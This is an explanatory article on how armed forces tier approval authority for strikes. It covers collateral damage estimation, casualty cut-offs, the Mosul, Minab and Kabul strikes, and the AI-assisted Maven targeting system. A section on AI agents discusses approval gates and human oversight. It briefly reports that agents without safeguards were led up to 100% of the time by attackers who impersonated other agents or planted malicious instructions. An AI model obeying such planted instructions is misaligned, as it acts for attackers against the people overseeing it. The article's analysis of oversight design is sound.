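# Tiered human release authority: military practice and AI agents

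## What release authority is and how militaries divide it into tiers

Release authority is the right to permit a particular consequential act, such as dropping a bomb, as distinct from the ability to carry it out. Armed forces sort these acts into approval tiers. Acts in the same tier require the same approver, and the greater the expected harm, the more senior the approver. Some designers of AI agents (AI systems that act through software tools or machines) now want similar tiers for them.

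### One request in Mosul

On the morning of 17 March 2017, Iraqi counter-terrorism troops were advancing into a Mosul district controlled by the Islamic State group when their observers saw two snipers firing from the second storey of a house and requested an air strike. *Executive Summary of the Investigation of the Alleged Civilian Casualty Incident* (Isler, 2017) describes how the request was approved. The Iraqi battalion and brigade commanders both agreed to it. An Iraqi air controller then prepared the request with advisers from the American-led Coalition and sent it to a strike cell in Erbil. Staff there checked the intelligence on the area, reviewed past reporting on where civilians lived, and chose a bomb and fuse to limit the damage. One officer in the cell, the Target Engagement Authority, positively identified the snipers, which means reaching reasonable certainty that the object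 of attack is a lawful military target. The same officer then determined that the rules allowed the strike and approved it.

Either Iraqi commander could have stopped the request, but neither could authorize the bomb's release because the aircraft belonged to the Coalition. The officer in Erbil could approve the request, reject it, or refer it to a higher command. Referral is part of standard American procedure. The Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a set of briefing slides, lists five questions for a commander to answer before a strike, and the fifth includes whether the decision has to go to the next level of command.

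Who must approve a strike depends mostly on how many civilians it might endanger. "It's levels. It's how many civilians we believe are potentially at risk," Colonel Steve Warren, a Pentagon spokesman in Baghdad, said in Military Times' *New rules in place for risking civilian casualties in Iraq* (2016). The three-star general who ran the campaign made some decisions and officers below him made others, while decisions on the deadliest strikes could still go to a four-star headquarters in Tampa, Florida.

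In Mosul, the officer knew of no civilians in the house, so the risk to civilians gave no reason to seek higher approval. The bomb set off explosives that Islamic State fighters had stored inside. Isler counted 105 dead civilians, nearly all sheltering on the lower floors. The approver's beliefs about a request determine which tier handles it, and in this case the officer was wrong about who was in the house.

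### Four things people confuse with it

NATO calls release authority over strikes "target engagement authority". *AJP-3.9*, NATO's targeting doctrine, defines it as the authority that a commander receives to approve the engagement of a target. The commander may delegate it to a lower level of command if the terms of the grant allow that. In Erbil, the term had come to mean the person who held the authority.

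Release authority is separate from the physical ability to release a weapon. The aircrew over Mosul were able to drop the bomb but had no right to do so until approval came from Erbil. Brady's *Putting the Enemy Back in CAS* gives a radio call modelled on a real strike from the same campaign, in which permission comes in two parts. A controller hundreds of kilometres away tells a crew that they have approval to hit a convoy they found themselves, but that they should expect weapons clearance only on the final run. Nuclear forces also fit locks that physically prevent a crew from using a weapon without authority.

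Legal permission to use force is broader than release authority. It comes from the law of war and from rules of engagement, which are orders stating when, against whom and on whose approval force may be used. Joint Staff J7's *Authorities* (2016), a guidance paper for American commanders, stresses that such rules permit force without directing anyone to use it, so a commander may still decide to hold fire. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2016), an earlier edition of the alliance's doctrine, adds that targeting guidance may be stricter than international law but never looser. Release authority must stay within both limits, and a lawful strike can still be beyond the powers of the officer on the spot. Having the rank to approve a strike also does not make it lawful. Even when the expected harm falls within the commander's approved level, the commander must still judge whether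 it is excessive for the military gain.

The person who approves an attack does not take on all the legal responsibility for it. Under NATO's 2016 doctrine, individuals at all levels are responsible for complying with the law of war, and those who carry out an attack must apply the law to the facts they have and any they should reasonably have obtained. Senior officers also remain responsible for decisions they delegate. Stanley McChrystal, the American general who led special operations forces in Iraq, delegated nearly all decisions to subordinates but insisted, in MIT Sloan's *Retired U.S. General Stanley McChrystal talks leadership strategy*, that "you always own responsibility".

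The power to stop an act under way is wider still, and mostly does not depend on rank as the power to approve one does. The 2016 doctrine requires forces to break off any engagement in progress once the expected civilian loss becomes excessive, and it does not specify what grade of officer must make that decision. A pilot who sees a family walk into the target area has to turn away, whoever approved the strike. This asymmetry is deliberate and sensible, since a wrongful stop usually means a lost opportunity, while a wrongful release kills people. It is harder to justify in air defence, where failing to fire can also lead to deaths.

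### Tiers in four fields

For NATO air strikes, the North Atlantic Council, where the member governments sit, sets how much collateral damage an operation may cause. The alliance's supreme commander in Europe passes all or part of that allowance to the task force commander, who can give smaller allowances to the commanders below. Commanders refer any target that would exceed their allowance to a higher level. Member states also set their own limits. Under NATO's current doctrine, a national representative refers any target beyond those limits to the home government, so one target can need separate approvals from NATO and a member state.

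In the American system, the highest tier is the president or the secretary of defense. According to the Joint Staff slides, one of them must approve any strike on a "sensitive target". A target is sensitive if the expected civilian harm or political consequences of striking it exceed a threshold set in advance. A threshold is the estimated consequence above which a decision must go to a higher tier.

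Air defence allows far less time for decisions. An area air defence commander sets the conditions under which others may act, and U.S. Air Force doctrine lets that commander delegate control over weapons status and fire orders to the tactical level. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-01*, an older manual on air and missile threats, says that commanders must typically carry out global missile defence "in a matter of minutes" and concludes that they should plan and rehearse beforehand.

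Before September 2001, only the president or the defense secretary could order a hijacked airliner shot down. The 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement No. 17* found that the hijack protocols presumed there would be time to work through the chains of command of the aviation authority and the air defence command, but on 11 September there was not. Within days the government gave two regional generals standing orders that let them authorize a shootdown. "If there's time, we'd go all the way to the president," General Eberhart, the head of North American air defence, said in *Generals Given Power to Order Downing of Jets*, a 2001 newspaper report.

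NATO warns that a commander who can approve a bombing may need higher approval for a cyber attack, and that the alliance may have no authority over its members' offensive cyber operations. In its doctrine, NATO calls the methods for estimating collateral damage from cyber attacks "nascent". The main worry is that effects will spread through connected systems. That probably explains much of the caution, because a threshold is hard to apply when nobody can estimate the consequences, and the safe default is to refer the decision to a higher level.

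In the United States, only the president can decide to use nuclear weapons, so release authority for them is not divided into tiers.

| Field | Who approves | What raises the level | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air strikes | Strike-cell officer, task force commander, regional commander, then defense secretary or president | Expected civilian deaths, type of target, political risk | Minutes for a moving target, days for a planned one |
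| Air defence | Area commander, who often delegates to tactical units | A civilian aircraft as the target, if time allows | Minutes or less |
| Cyber operations | Often someone more senior than for an air strike; states keep control of their own tools | Possible spread to other systems | Usually long, since access takes preparation |
| Nuclear weapons | In the United States, the president | Nothing; the decision is already at the top | Minutes if missiles are in flight |

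### What tiers buy and what they cost

Armed forces divide release authority into tiers to get better judgement. A senior headquarters has lawyers, weapons specialists and more intelligence than a battalion under fire. It also sees more of the campaign, which helps because lawyers weigh civilian harm against the advantage of an attack considered as a whole. A battalion commander knows what snipers are doing to the battalion, but the headquarters can better judge whether the street is worth taking that day.

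Tiers also make it possible to identify who made a decision. Under NATO's 2016 doctrine, commanders are to keep formal records of targeting decisions and the advice behind them, so that they can answer legal challenges. The remaining purpose of tiers is political control. Because targeting is politically sensitive, the doctrine explicitly keeps policy at the highest practical level while delegating authority for execution to the lowest practicable one. Elected leaders can change this division of authority whenever they choose. In February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth confirmed a policy under which American commanders could carry out air strikes without case-by-case approval from Washington. Air & Space Forces Magazine (2025) reported that some high-profile strikes had required approval from senior White House and Pentagon officials under President Biden.

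Sending requests up to a senior commander causes delay. A militant driving along an open road may be a target for only a few minutes, and by 2016 commanders in Iraq wanted to stop sending requests to Tampa for that reason. It also puts the decision further from the facts, which is harder to see and may be worse. McChrystal told an audience at MIT Sloan that information "tends to get homogenized on the way up", so the senior person decides based on a cleaner account than the one on the ground. McChrystal blamed the system for this rather than bad faith.

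Senior officers also have limited time. The Mosul strike was the sixth of 81 weapons engagements that the Coalition carried out that day in support of one Iraqi force. A general who reviewed them all would have faced one every eighteen minutes around the clock, and approval would have become a formality.

### The case for deciding low

Mission command is a mainstream military doctrine in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and within what limits, then leave the rest to them. Joint Staff J7 describes it as a way to speed up decisions by moving approval lower in the chain of command. J7 acknowledges that delegation carries risk, which commanders are to manage through trust and a shared understanding of who may do what.

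McChrystal's record is the best-known argument for delegating release authority. When he took over special operations in Iraq, he approved every operation, about four a month. Two years later, "We were doing 300 a month, and I ..." he said in Trajectory Magazine's *Shifting Culture for a Complex World* (2015). He also stopped having subordinates bring him targets after he had gone to sleep. County News reported that he told them to use their own best judgement in authorising air strikes so they wouldn't miss the chance. He could watch every raid live on video and talk to the troops by radio, but chose not to because they were on the scene and he was not.

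This is a strong case, with two gaps. The figures measure the pace of the raids but not how many of the 300 were mistakes. And the argument for letting the people present decide works best for a raid, where they can look into the room. Nobody on the Coalition side could see into the house in Mosul, so moving that decision down to the front line would not have revealed the fact that mattered. A reviewer at War on the Rocks raised a different doubt, that McChrystal's system depends on a loyalty which American military teams take for granted and many other organisations cannot.

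### Agents, gates and loops

Until about 2022, a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) only took an input and returned an output. An AI agent takes actions to pursue a goal. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026), written for Brazil's armed forces, describes this process as a loop. The system reasons about the goal, takes an action such as querying a database or calling another program, observes the result, and adjusts its plan. It repeats these steps until it reaches the goal or a human steps in.

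An approval gate is a point where an agent must wait until an authorised person consents. In the Brazilian design, any recommendation that could affect operational or weapon systems has to pass one. Engineers call this having a human "in the loop". A human "on the loop" watches a system that acts by itself and can stop it, like a sailor supervising a gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles. In military terms, only the person in the loop holds release authority. Having a human on the loop protects people only if the supervisor has time to notice a mistake before the system does something irreversible.

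Developers have turned to tiers because it is unworkable to have a human approve every action or none. An agent on a long job may take hundreds of actions, most of them trivial. A human who must approve each one ends up like the general with 81 strikes to review, but without any approval, errors take effect at machine speed. Braga and colleagues cite research in which agents got markedly worse as tasks grew longer, and tests in which attackers who impersonated other agents or planted malicious instructions succeeded up to 100% of the time against systems without adequate safeguards. Tiers reserve human review for actions that would do the most damage if wrong. The rest get standing permission, a rule that lets an agent take a class of actions without asking each time. In the Brazilian version, an agent on administrative work may gather non-sensitive data and write reports fairly freely, while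 in tactical use anything that affects a weapon stays under direct human control. The design exists only on paper so far, and it assigns permissions by type of work, whereas a strike cell assigns them by expected harm.

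## How an estimate of civilian deaths decides who must approve a strike

Before a strike, American analysts produce a collateral damage estimate, a standard forecast of harm to civilians and civilian objects that allows a strike cell to sort requests by expected harm. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out how to produce one. In that version, the estimate helped determine who could approve a strike. If the expected number of civilian casualties, including the injured as well as the dead, exceeded a casualty cut-off value, the strike had to go to a higher authority. The Pentagon dropped the cut-off from its doctrine in 2018 but kept the estimation method.

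### Five questions and five levels

Under the 2015 instruction, staff have to answer five questions before any strike:

1. Do we have positive identification of the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected buildings or hazards such as chemical stores within the weapon's reach?
3. Could we spare them with a different weapon, or by using this one differently, and still do the job?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties do we expect?
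5. Would the harm be excessive for the military gain, and does the decision have to go up a level?

Analysts first try to remove the risk to civilians by changing the bomb, the fuze or the point of impact. They estimate casualties only if civilians are still at risk. The fifth question covers both whether the expected casualties are excessive and whether the local commander has the authority to approve the strike, and these can have different answers. Two expected casualties may be excessive for a minor target, while twenty may be lawful but require a higher commander's approval.

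The analyst looks for a safe way to strike in up to five levels of analysis. At each of the first four, the analyst marks the area around the target where the weapon poses more than an accepted risk. If that area contains no civilians or civilian objects, the rating is low and the analysis stops. Otherwise, the rating is high and the analyst moves to the next level, which allows a narrower choice of weapons and usually gives a smaller danger area.

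| Level | Weapon the analyst assumes | Risk that sets the danger area |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost any conventional weapon in the American inventory | 10% chance of a serious wound to someone standing in the open |
| 2 | Any precision-guided weapon | The same |
| 3 | A particular warhead and fuze | The same |
| 4 | A particular warhead, usually set to burst underground or inside the target | 1% structural damage to nearby buildings from blast |
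| 5 | The weapon chosen at the earlier levels | None; the analyst estimates casualties |

A target leaves the process at the first level where the rating is low. An ammunition dump alone in the desert leaves at level 1, and the crew may use nearly any bomb. A dump with a farmhouse some way off might leave at level 3, but then the crew must use the warhead and fuze assumed in that rating, or a warhead with a smaller reach. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that each added restriction can raise the risk to the aircrew and the risk that the strike fails.

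Some targets need a casualty estimate whatever the danger areas show. These include "dual-use" targets, which serve both soldiers and civilians, as power stations often do, and targets where the enemy is holding civilians as human shields. A target with several aimpoints normally takes the highest rating among them, so a target with aimpoints rated 2 Low, 3 Low and 4 Low is rated 4 Low.

### The arithmetic at level 5

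At level 5 the analyst accepts that civilians are within reach of the weapon and estimates how many it will kill or injure. For each building affected, the analyst multiplies length by width by number of floors, then takes the share of that floor space inside the danger area. A regional table gives the usual number of people per 1,000 square feet in homes, schools, shops and so on, by day, by night and during special events. The last term is the casualty factor, the fraction of those people likely to be killed or hurt:

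Casualty estimate = (affected area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × population density × casualty factor

The casualty factor is either 1.0 or 0.25. It is 1.0 for people in the open and for people in a building with any part in the inner half of the danger area. It is 0.25 for people in a building that reaches only into the outer half. The analyst adds up the results for all the buildings, includes any human shields, and rounds up.

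Suppose an armed group runs a command post beside a four-storey apartment block. The block measures 60 by 50 feet, so it has 12,000 square feet of floor space. The local commander's cut-off value is 5. Planners consider two aimpoints, one on the side of the command post away from the apartments and one close to them. All the figures are invented.

| Invented case | Affected area (sq ft) | People per 1,000 sq ft | Casualty factor | Estimate |
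|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far aimpoint, day | 3,000 | 4 | 0.25 | 3 |
| Far aimpoint, night | 3,000 | 10 | 0.25 | 8 (rounded up from 7.5) |
| Near aimpoint, day | 6,000 | 4 | 1.0 | 24 |
| Near aimpoint, night | 6,000 | 10 | 1.0 | 60 |

With the far aimpoint, the daytime estimate of 3 is within the cut-off. The target is rated 5 Low with the restriction "day attack only", and the local commander can approve the strike. With the near aimpoint, the estimate exceeds 5 at any hour, so the target is rated 5 High and the local commander cannot approve the strike, although the enemy in the command post and the value of killing them are the same.

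Guesses about population density can change who must approve a strike. If the regional table listed seven people per 1,000 square feet by day instead of four, the estimate for the far aimpoint would be 6, and that strike would need higher approval too. The Joint Chiefs of Staff insist that nobody should present a level 5 estimate as a precise casualty count. But applying a cut-off means treating it as one, because raising the estimate from 5 to 6 takes the decision away from the commander.

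### Sensitive targets

Under the formal rule in 2015, an estimate above the cut-off made a strike "CDE 5-High" (CDE is collateral damage estimation). Every 5-High target counted as "sensitive" and went to the secretary of defense or the president for review, unless orders had delegated that authority. A target with a low estimate could also be sensitive, for instance if the blast might cross a border or release toxic chemicals.

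Adams (2017) describes the cut-off as the most civilian casualties a decision maker had authority to risk on each target. The president or the defense secretary could set it for an operation, and if they did not, the regional commander could. In practice, according to Defense Daily, a strike over the cut-off might go first to a headquarters below Washington.

The limit applied to each target separately, so it did not cap the total across strikes. A commander with a cut-off of five could approve ten strikes with four expected casualties each, forty in all, without having to ask anyone.

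### No-strike lists

A no-strike list protects places because of what they are, even if few people are likely to be inside. Each regional command keeps a list for the countries in its area, and staff must check every target against the latest version before an attack. The Joint Staff slides divide protected places into two categories. The more sensitive category includes hospitals, schools, religious sites, refugee camps and dams. The other includes housing, markets, public utilities and any building whose purpose is unknown.

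A site on the no-strike list, such as a school, may become a lawful target if fighters store weapons there. Normally, the regional commander or a delegate must take it off the list before forces may attack it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff allow forces to skip this step if intelligence confirms military use and the strike is urgent, or if troops are taking fire from the building. A separate restricted-target list contains lawful military targets that commanders may attack only by certain means or with a particular person's approval.

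Lists and estimates go out of date. In a city full of displaced families, the number of people in a house can change overnight. Analysts are supposed to work from images no more than 90 days old, but a commander can extend that to 180 days if there is no sign of change.

### What the estimate leaves out

The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that the method leaves out several risks. The danger areas allow for a weapon's normal inaccuracy but assume that it works as designed, so they don't account for malfunctions, unforeseen delivery errors, or a pilot who changes tactics on the final run. The method also leaves out people whose presence nobody can predict, such as pedestrians or drivers on a nearby road. It excludes secondary explosions, in which a bomb sets off fuel or ammunition at the target, because analysts cannot forecast them consistently.

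According to a footnote in the instruction, operational experience indicates that most collateral damage incidents come from misidentifying the target. That mistake happens at the first question, before any calculation, and confirming the target's identity is not the estimating analyst's job. Even a careful estimate of the harm around a house does not help if the people inside are not who the staff think they are.

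### Mosul al-Jadida

The strike on the two Mosul snipers, in the city's al-Jadida district, involved two of these gaps. The strike cell chose a single guided bomb with 192 pounds of explosive and a delayed fuze, and expected it to affect only the second floor. Later engineering analysis supported that expectation. Isler reported that the bomb alone should have damaged no more than 16 to 20% of the building. But the explosives hidden at the back of the same floor had more than four times the bomb's explosive weight, and they made the building collapse.

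The count of 105 civilian dead is still disputed. According to witnesses and news reports, another 36 people were in the building, but Isler found too little evidence to say what had happened to them. Airwars (2022), a British group that tracks civilian harm, lists other sources' counts, which range from 61 dead, according to the Iraqi military, to claims of as many as 520. Iraqi civil defence workers at the scene reported at least 137 bodies.

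Isler concluded that the approving officer could not have predicted the presence of the civilians or the effect of the hidden explosives. That seems fair for the explosives, which the method excludes anyway, but it is less clear for the civilians. Iraqi troops had watched the area for three days and seen nobody enter the house. However, bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for the two days before the strike, according to Defense Daily, and U.S. Central Command (CENTCOM), the regional headquarters, received conflicting reports on whether the risk to civilians was high.

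A level 5 estimate might not have helped much. Isler describes the target as a fighting position. If the staff had classed the house as dual-use, the rules would have required them to count the people inside. Without specific intelligence, they would have taken a density from the regional table, which reflects ordinary use. The formula would probably have produced a figure for a household or two, but the house held more than a hundred people because a well-known neighbour had invited displaced families to shelter there.

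A more senior approver might not have decided differently either. In the fuller investigation that Defense Daily quotes, Isler found that the officer in Erbil, who had the authority to refuse the strike, would have done so if he had known about the civilians. Sending the request higher would have helped only if it had led someone to follow up the conflicting reports.

### The dispute over the number

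Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who worked on drone operations in 2001, traces the cut-off to a missed chance to strike the Taliban leader Mullah Omar on the first night of the war in Afghanistan. A drone crew found Omar getting into a car in Kandahar, but a CENTCOM lawyer blocked the strike because nobody could prove that the four people around him were not civilians. Gersten told Defense Daily that CENTCOM held a conference some months later to agree on numbers in advance, so that a commander with a limit of six and a count of four could go ahead without another argument.

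The limit varied widely. It was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Later it depended on the target, and Gersten put it at 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. It was zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* describes a strike in Hatra, Iraq, that killed civilians even though the limit was zero. Military investigators found that the strike had violated the limit.

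In 2018 the Pentagon removed cut-off values from its doctrine. A spokesman told Defense Daily that it had not found them "to be either effective or useful". Some specialists in civilian harm thought this was a mistake. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who had advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff on human rights, called the number a "forcing mechanism", without which commanders might never discuss how many civilian deaths they would accept. Chris Woods, then the director of Airwars, argued that the number made officers far from the fighting think about the people under the bombs, and that lower limits led to fewer civilian casualties. Woods may well be right that casualties were lower under lower limits, but it is hard to know how much of the difference the limits caused, because governments may also choose low limits for campaigns in which holding fire is less risky.

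The objection to the cut-off is that it can become a quota, an allowance of deaths that a commander feels free to use. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (2017) came close to making this objection when it described the cut-off as the number of innocent people each command was authorized to kill incidentally. Gersten's account gives the objection some support, because in it the number existed partly to make lawyers stand down. Formally, staying under the limit never made a strike lawful. Graham (2018), in *The Non-combatant Casualty Cut-off Value*, also rejects the charge that using such a value is a war crime, arguing that it does not fit the mental element required by the International Criminal Court's statute. Even if using a cut-off is not a crime, it could still weaken a commander's judgement. If cut-offs worked as quotas, estimates should cluster just below them, but neither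 Woods nor Gersten offers figures that would show whether they do.

David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, objected specifically to a limit of zero. He argued that it went far beyond what the law requires and gave the Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. His objection is a reason to raise the limit or make referral faster, but not a reason to have no limit.

Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting analyst, told Defense Daily that in more than 20 years of work on the subject he had not seen the Pentagon reconcile its predictions with the actual numbers of dead. For the 2003 invasion of Iraq, he and his colleagues had relied on old census figures. Larry Lewis, who co-wrote a study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, also saw differences between predicted and actual harm and wanted statistics on how well the estimating tools performed. The Pentagon replied that it was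 generally not practical to isolate the effect of one tool. Garlasco's objection is the strongest of these because it undermines any threshold, high or low. If the estimates are wrong by an unknown amount, junior officers will decide on some dangerous strikes and generals on some safe ones.

A rough number might still be worth having if it made somebody stop and think, but Gersten's experience is discouraging. As a deputy commander in the war against the Islamic State, he sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin, then the head of CENTCOM, to ask for authority to risk 15 casualties. Austin told him "100 times out of 100" to do what he thought best. The limit forced a conversation, as Holewinski wanted, but by this account it never changed the decision. Gersten may have brought only good cases because he knew he would have to defend them, or the calls may have been a formality.

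### Practice since 2018

The instruction that replaced the 2015 version is classified. By 2021, Garlasco was arguing that the cut-off had been superseded by a wider programme of civilian harm mitigation that included training, planning teams, investigations and payments to victims. In 2022 the Pentagon launched a strategy of this kind, which called for planners to map where civilians were in real time and to study the risks in more depth before an attack. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025 and also lowered the level of authorization needed for lethal force.

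In July, Turse (2026) reported in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon had since cut key staff who worked on protecting civilians, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. Having fewer staff and records will probably make it harder to compare estimates with results, which Garlasco and Lewis had asked for. It is not publicly known whether any current operation has a numerical cut-off. Commanders used to set the numbers in the rules of engagement for each operation, and they could do so again without announcing it.

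## Correct approvals resting on wrong facts

An officer who approves a strike relies on a description of the target, and that description can be false. If it is, the strike can hit people nobody meant to attack, even when the officer has the right authority, consults the lawyers and stays within every limit. Sometimes the error puts the request in too low a tier, as happened in Mosul. In other cases, the target was actually a working school or an aid worker's car, and no commander at any level could lawfully have approved the strike knowing that.

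Approving a strike based on a false description of the target is a different failure from breaking a limit, as in the Hatra strike, or judging badly. A wiser superior may overrule a commander who knows that twenty civilians are in a building and wrongly thinks the target worth their lives. A false description is harder to correct from above because the superior receives it along with the request. It also distorts the collateral damage estimate. *When Intelligence Fails*, Just Security's legal analysis of the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, points out that an officer who took the school for an unoccupied military building might have seen minimal risk to civilians.

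### Minab, 28 February 2026

On the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, at least one missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab during the morning session. Very little about the strike is official. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. President Trump at first blamed Iran. But eight munitions experts who reviewed a video for the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) saw what appeared to be a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting a building near the school, and neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. Most of the account of how the school became a target comes from anonymous officials.

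The school building had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The evidence for this is satellite images, which outsiders can check. They show a wall between the school and the base from 2015, separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017. It is less clear when lessons began there.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which keeps the American database of possible targets, still listed the building as military. People briefed on a preliminary inquiry told The New York Times (2026) that CENTCOM officers used the agency's outdated data to create the coordinates for the strike. Sources disagree about what the staff thought they were hitting. One of the Washington Post's sources described the listed target as a factory, while another knew of an arms depot in the same area and could not tell whether officials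 had confused the two.

An agency is responsible for keeping each entry in the database current. In this case it was probably the DIA or CENTCOM's intelligence staff, a person familiar with the process told the Washington Post. Specialists add buildings years in advance, with several layers of oversight. After that, an entry may go unexamined until someone considers a strike, according to a former senior defense official in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*.

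At least one analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives this account from a Los Angeles Times report, and adds that staff reviewed the building several times without updating the entry. Senator Tim Kaine wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth that after the analyst raised the concern, the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" (Kaine, 2026). Kaine asked what formal procedure analysts have for reporting such doubts.

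Three unnamed sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform also contained alerts that old intelligence needed to be verified again (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a summary of the same CNN report for China's state news agency, attributes the unchecked intelligence to pressure from Pentagon leaders for targets. Analysts were short of time, so they first updated "high-tier" targets, mobile threats such as missile launchers and aircraft, and left "low-tier" sites like the one in Minab for later. This was a reasonable way to protect American forces, since mobile threats change location, but the use of a fixed building can also change.

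Senior commanders then approved strikes on sites whose intelligence still needed checking. Two sources told CNN's Cohen that the commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" (*US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). CENTCOM did not respond when The New Arab asked about the allegation. A three-star officer usually approves such targets, and more sensitive ones can go higher, but the Washington Post could not establish who approved this one.

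It is also unclear whether the target went through vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. American doctrine makes vetting optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a new campaign. Three people familiar with the process told the Washington Post that, given the speed and scale of the operation, older targets might not have been rechecked.

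No published account of Minab suggests that anyone in the chain of approval knew the building was a school. But if CNN's sources are right, somebody senior knew that the intelligence was old and chose to use it as if it were current. In that case, Minab is only partly an example of an innocent approver with bad information, and seniority made things worse by giving someone the power to waive a check.

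### The dead and the inquiry

Estimates of the number killed range from 157 to 182. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives at least 157, including 120 schoolchildren and at least 26 staff. Just Security reports at least 165, and Iranian officials at first gave at least 175. Iranian state media later reported 168 children and 14 adults. The estimates therefore differ mostly in the number of children. Democrats in the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote in July that a toll of 175 would make this the American military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991.

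The number of missiles is also uncertain. Just Security describes three impacts on the school compound and reports that after the first, the principal moved pupils to a prayer room, which the second then hit. Associated Press (2026) refers only to at least one American missile. If there were three, investigators need to establish whether anyone had a chance to reassess the target between strikes.

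The Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. CENTCOM completed a first review within days, and Cooper then ordered a formal investigation by an officer from outside the command. Such an investigation can lead to disciplinary action, Reuters (2026) reported. The officer submitted findings to CENTCOM in April. In May Cooper told Congress that the work was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). The report was still with CENTCOM in July.

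CNN's sources also complained that, as of early July, nobody had ordered a DIA review of the Minab strike, though the agency's analysts almost always carry out an in-depth review of all the relevant imagery and intelligence after a notable strike. A U.S. official replied that the investigation was meant to replace that review, and that it had taken longer because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. Even if that is true, the command whose officers set the coordinates still controls the report on how those coordinates came to be wrong.

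### Maven's disputed part

The Maven Smart System, Palantir's military planning platform, combines intelligence from many sources and presents it to commanders. At the time it ran partly on Claude, Anthropic's language model. The Washington Post reported that during planning for Iran, Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. By 11 March, twelve days into the war, CENTCOM had hit 5,500 targets, about one every three minutes. Cooper said publicly that AI tools could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days, and that humans would always make the final decision to shoot.

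Officials disagree about whether Maven contributed to the mistake. Those who spoke to The New York Times in March thought new technology was an unlikely cause and blamed ordinary human error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information than human analysts. But in September, *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials familiar with the investigation listed heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems among the failures, along with old intelligence, the wrong classification and compressed timelines. Outlook India reported the same month that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

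These accounts can be reconciled. The false entry predated Maven's use in this war, and a former senior defense official told the Washington Post that it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a target list. So AI probably did not create the error, but it may have passed it on in a more convincing form. Just Security warns that software built on old DIA labels could have "laundered" one into the strike package with a false air of analytical confidence. A commander who sees a ranked list with precise coordinates may not ask when anyone last checked the building. No public evidence yet shows whether Maven displayed the age of the Minab entry or where it ranked the site.

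### What CENTCOM changed

CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system. According to The Yeshiva World, Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts tell whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has added more open-source information about civilian activity and strengthened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

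These changes address the failure at Minab, where public information would have exposed the mistake because information about the school had been online for years. Some targeting experts had proposed a similar check that would automatically compare targets with services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person.

But Maven cannot correct the authoritative databases. If it flags a school that the DIA lists as a naval building, the DIA's entry stays wrong until a person changes it, and anyone who consults the entry elsewhere still sees a naval building. The main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative one, according to the Los Angeles Times report.

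Better flags also don't stop a commander from overriding them. According to CNN, the databases already had warnings in February and commanders went ahead anyway. The new system will produce more warnings, and busy people can still dismiss them. It would be safer to block approval of any fixed target with an unresolved flag until a named officer records a reason for proceeding. That would slow approval of every such target, including the many where the old entry was right.

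### Kabul, 29 August 2021

Staff were watching the target live before the American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, so old data cannot explain the error. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport, where the United States was evacuating people. Intelligence reports warned of another attack, involving a white Toyota Corolla. A strike cell followed such a car for about eight hours and then fired a missile at it in a family courtyard. The strike killed the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and nine of his relatives, seven of them children.

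The tactical commander decided to fire, officials said, and was entitled to do so under rules on self-defence against an imminent attack. The Pentagon defended the strike until 17 September, when General Kenneth McKenzie, then the head of CENTCOM, said it had been a mistake and took full responsibility for it.

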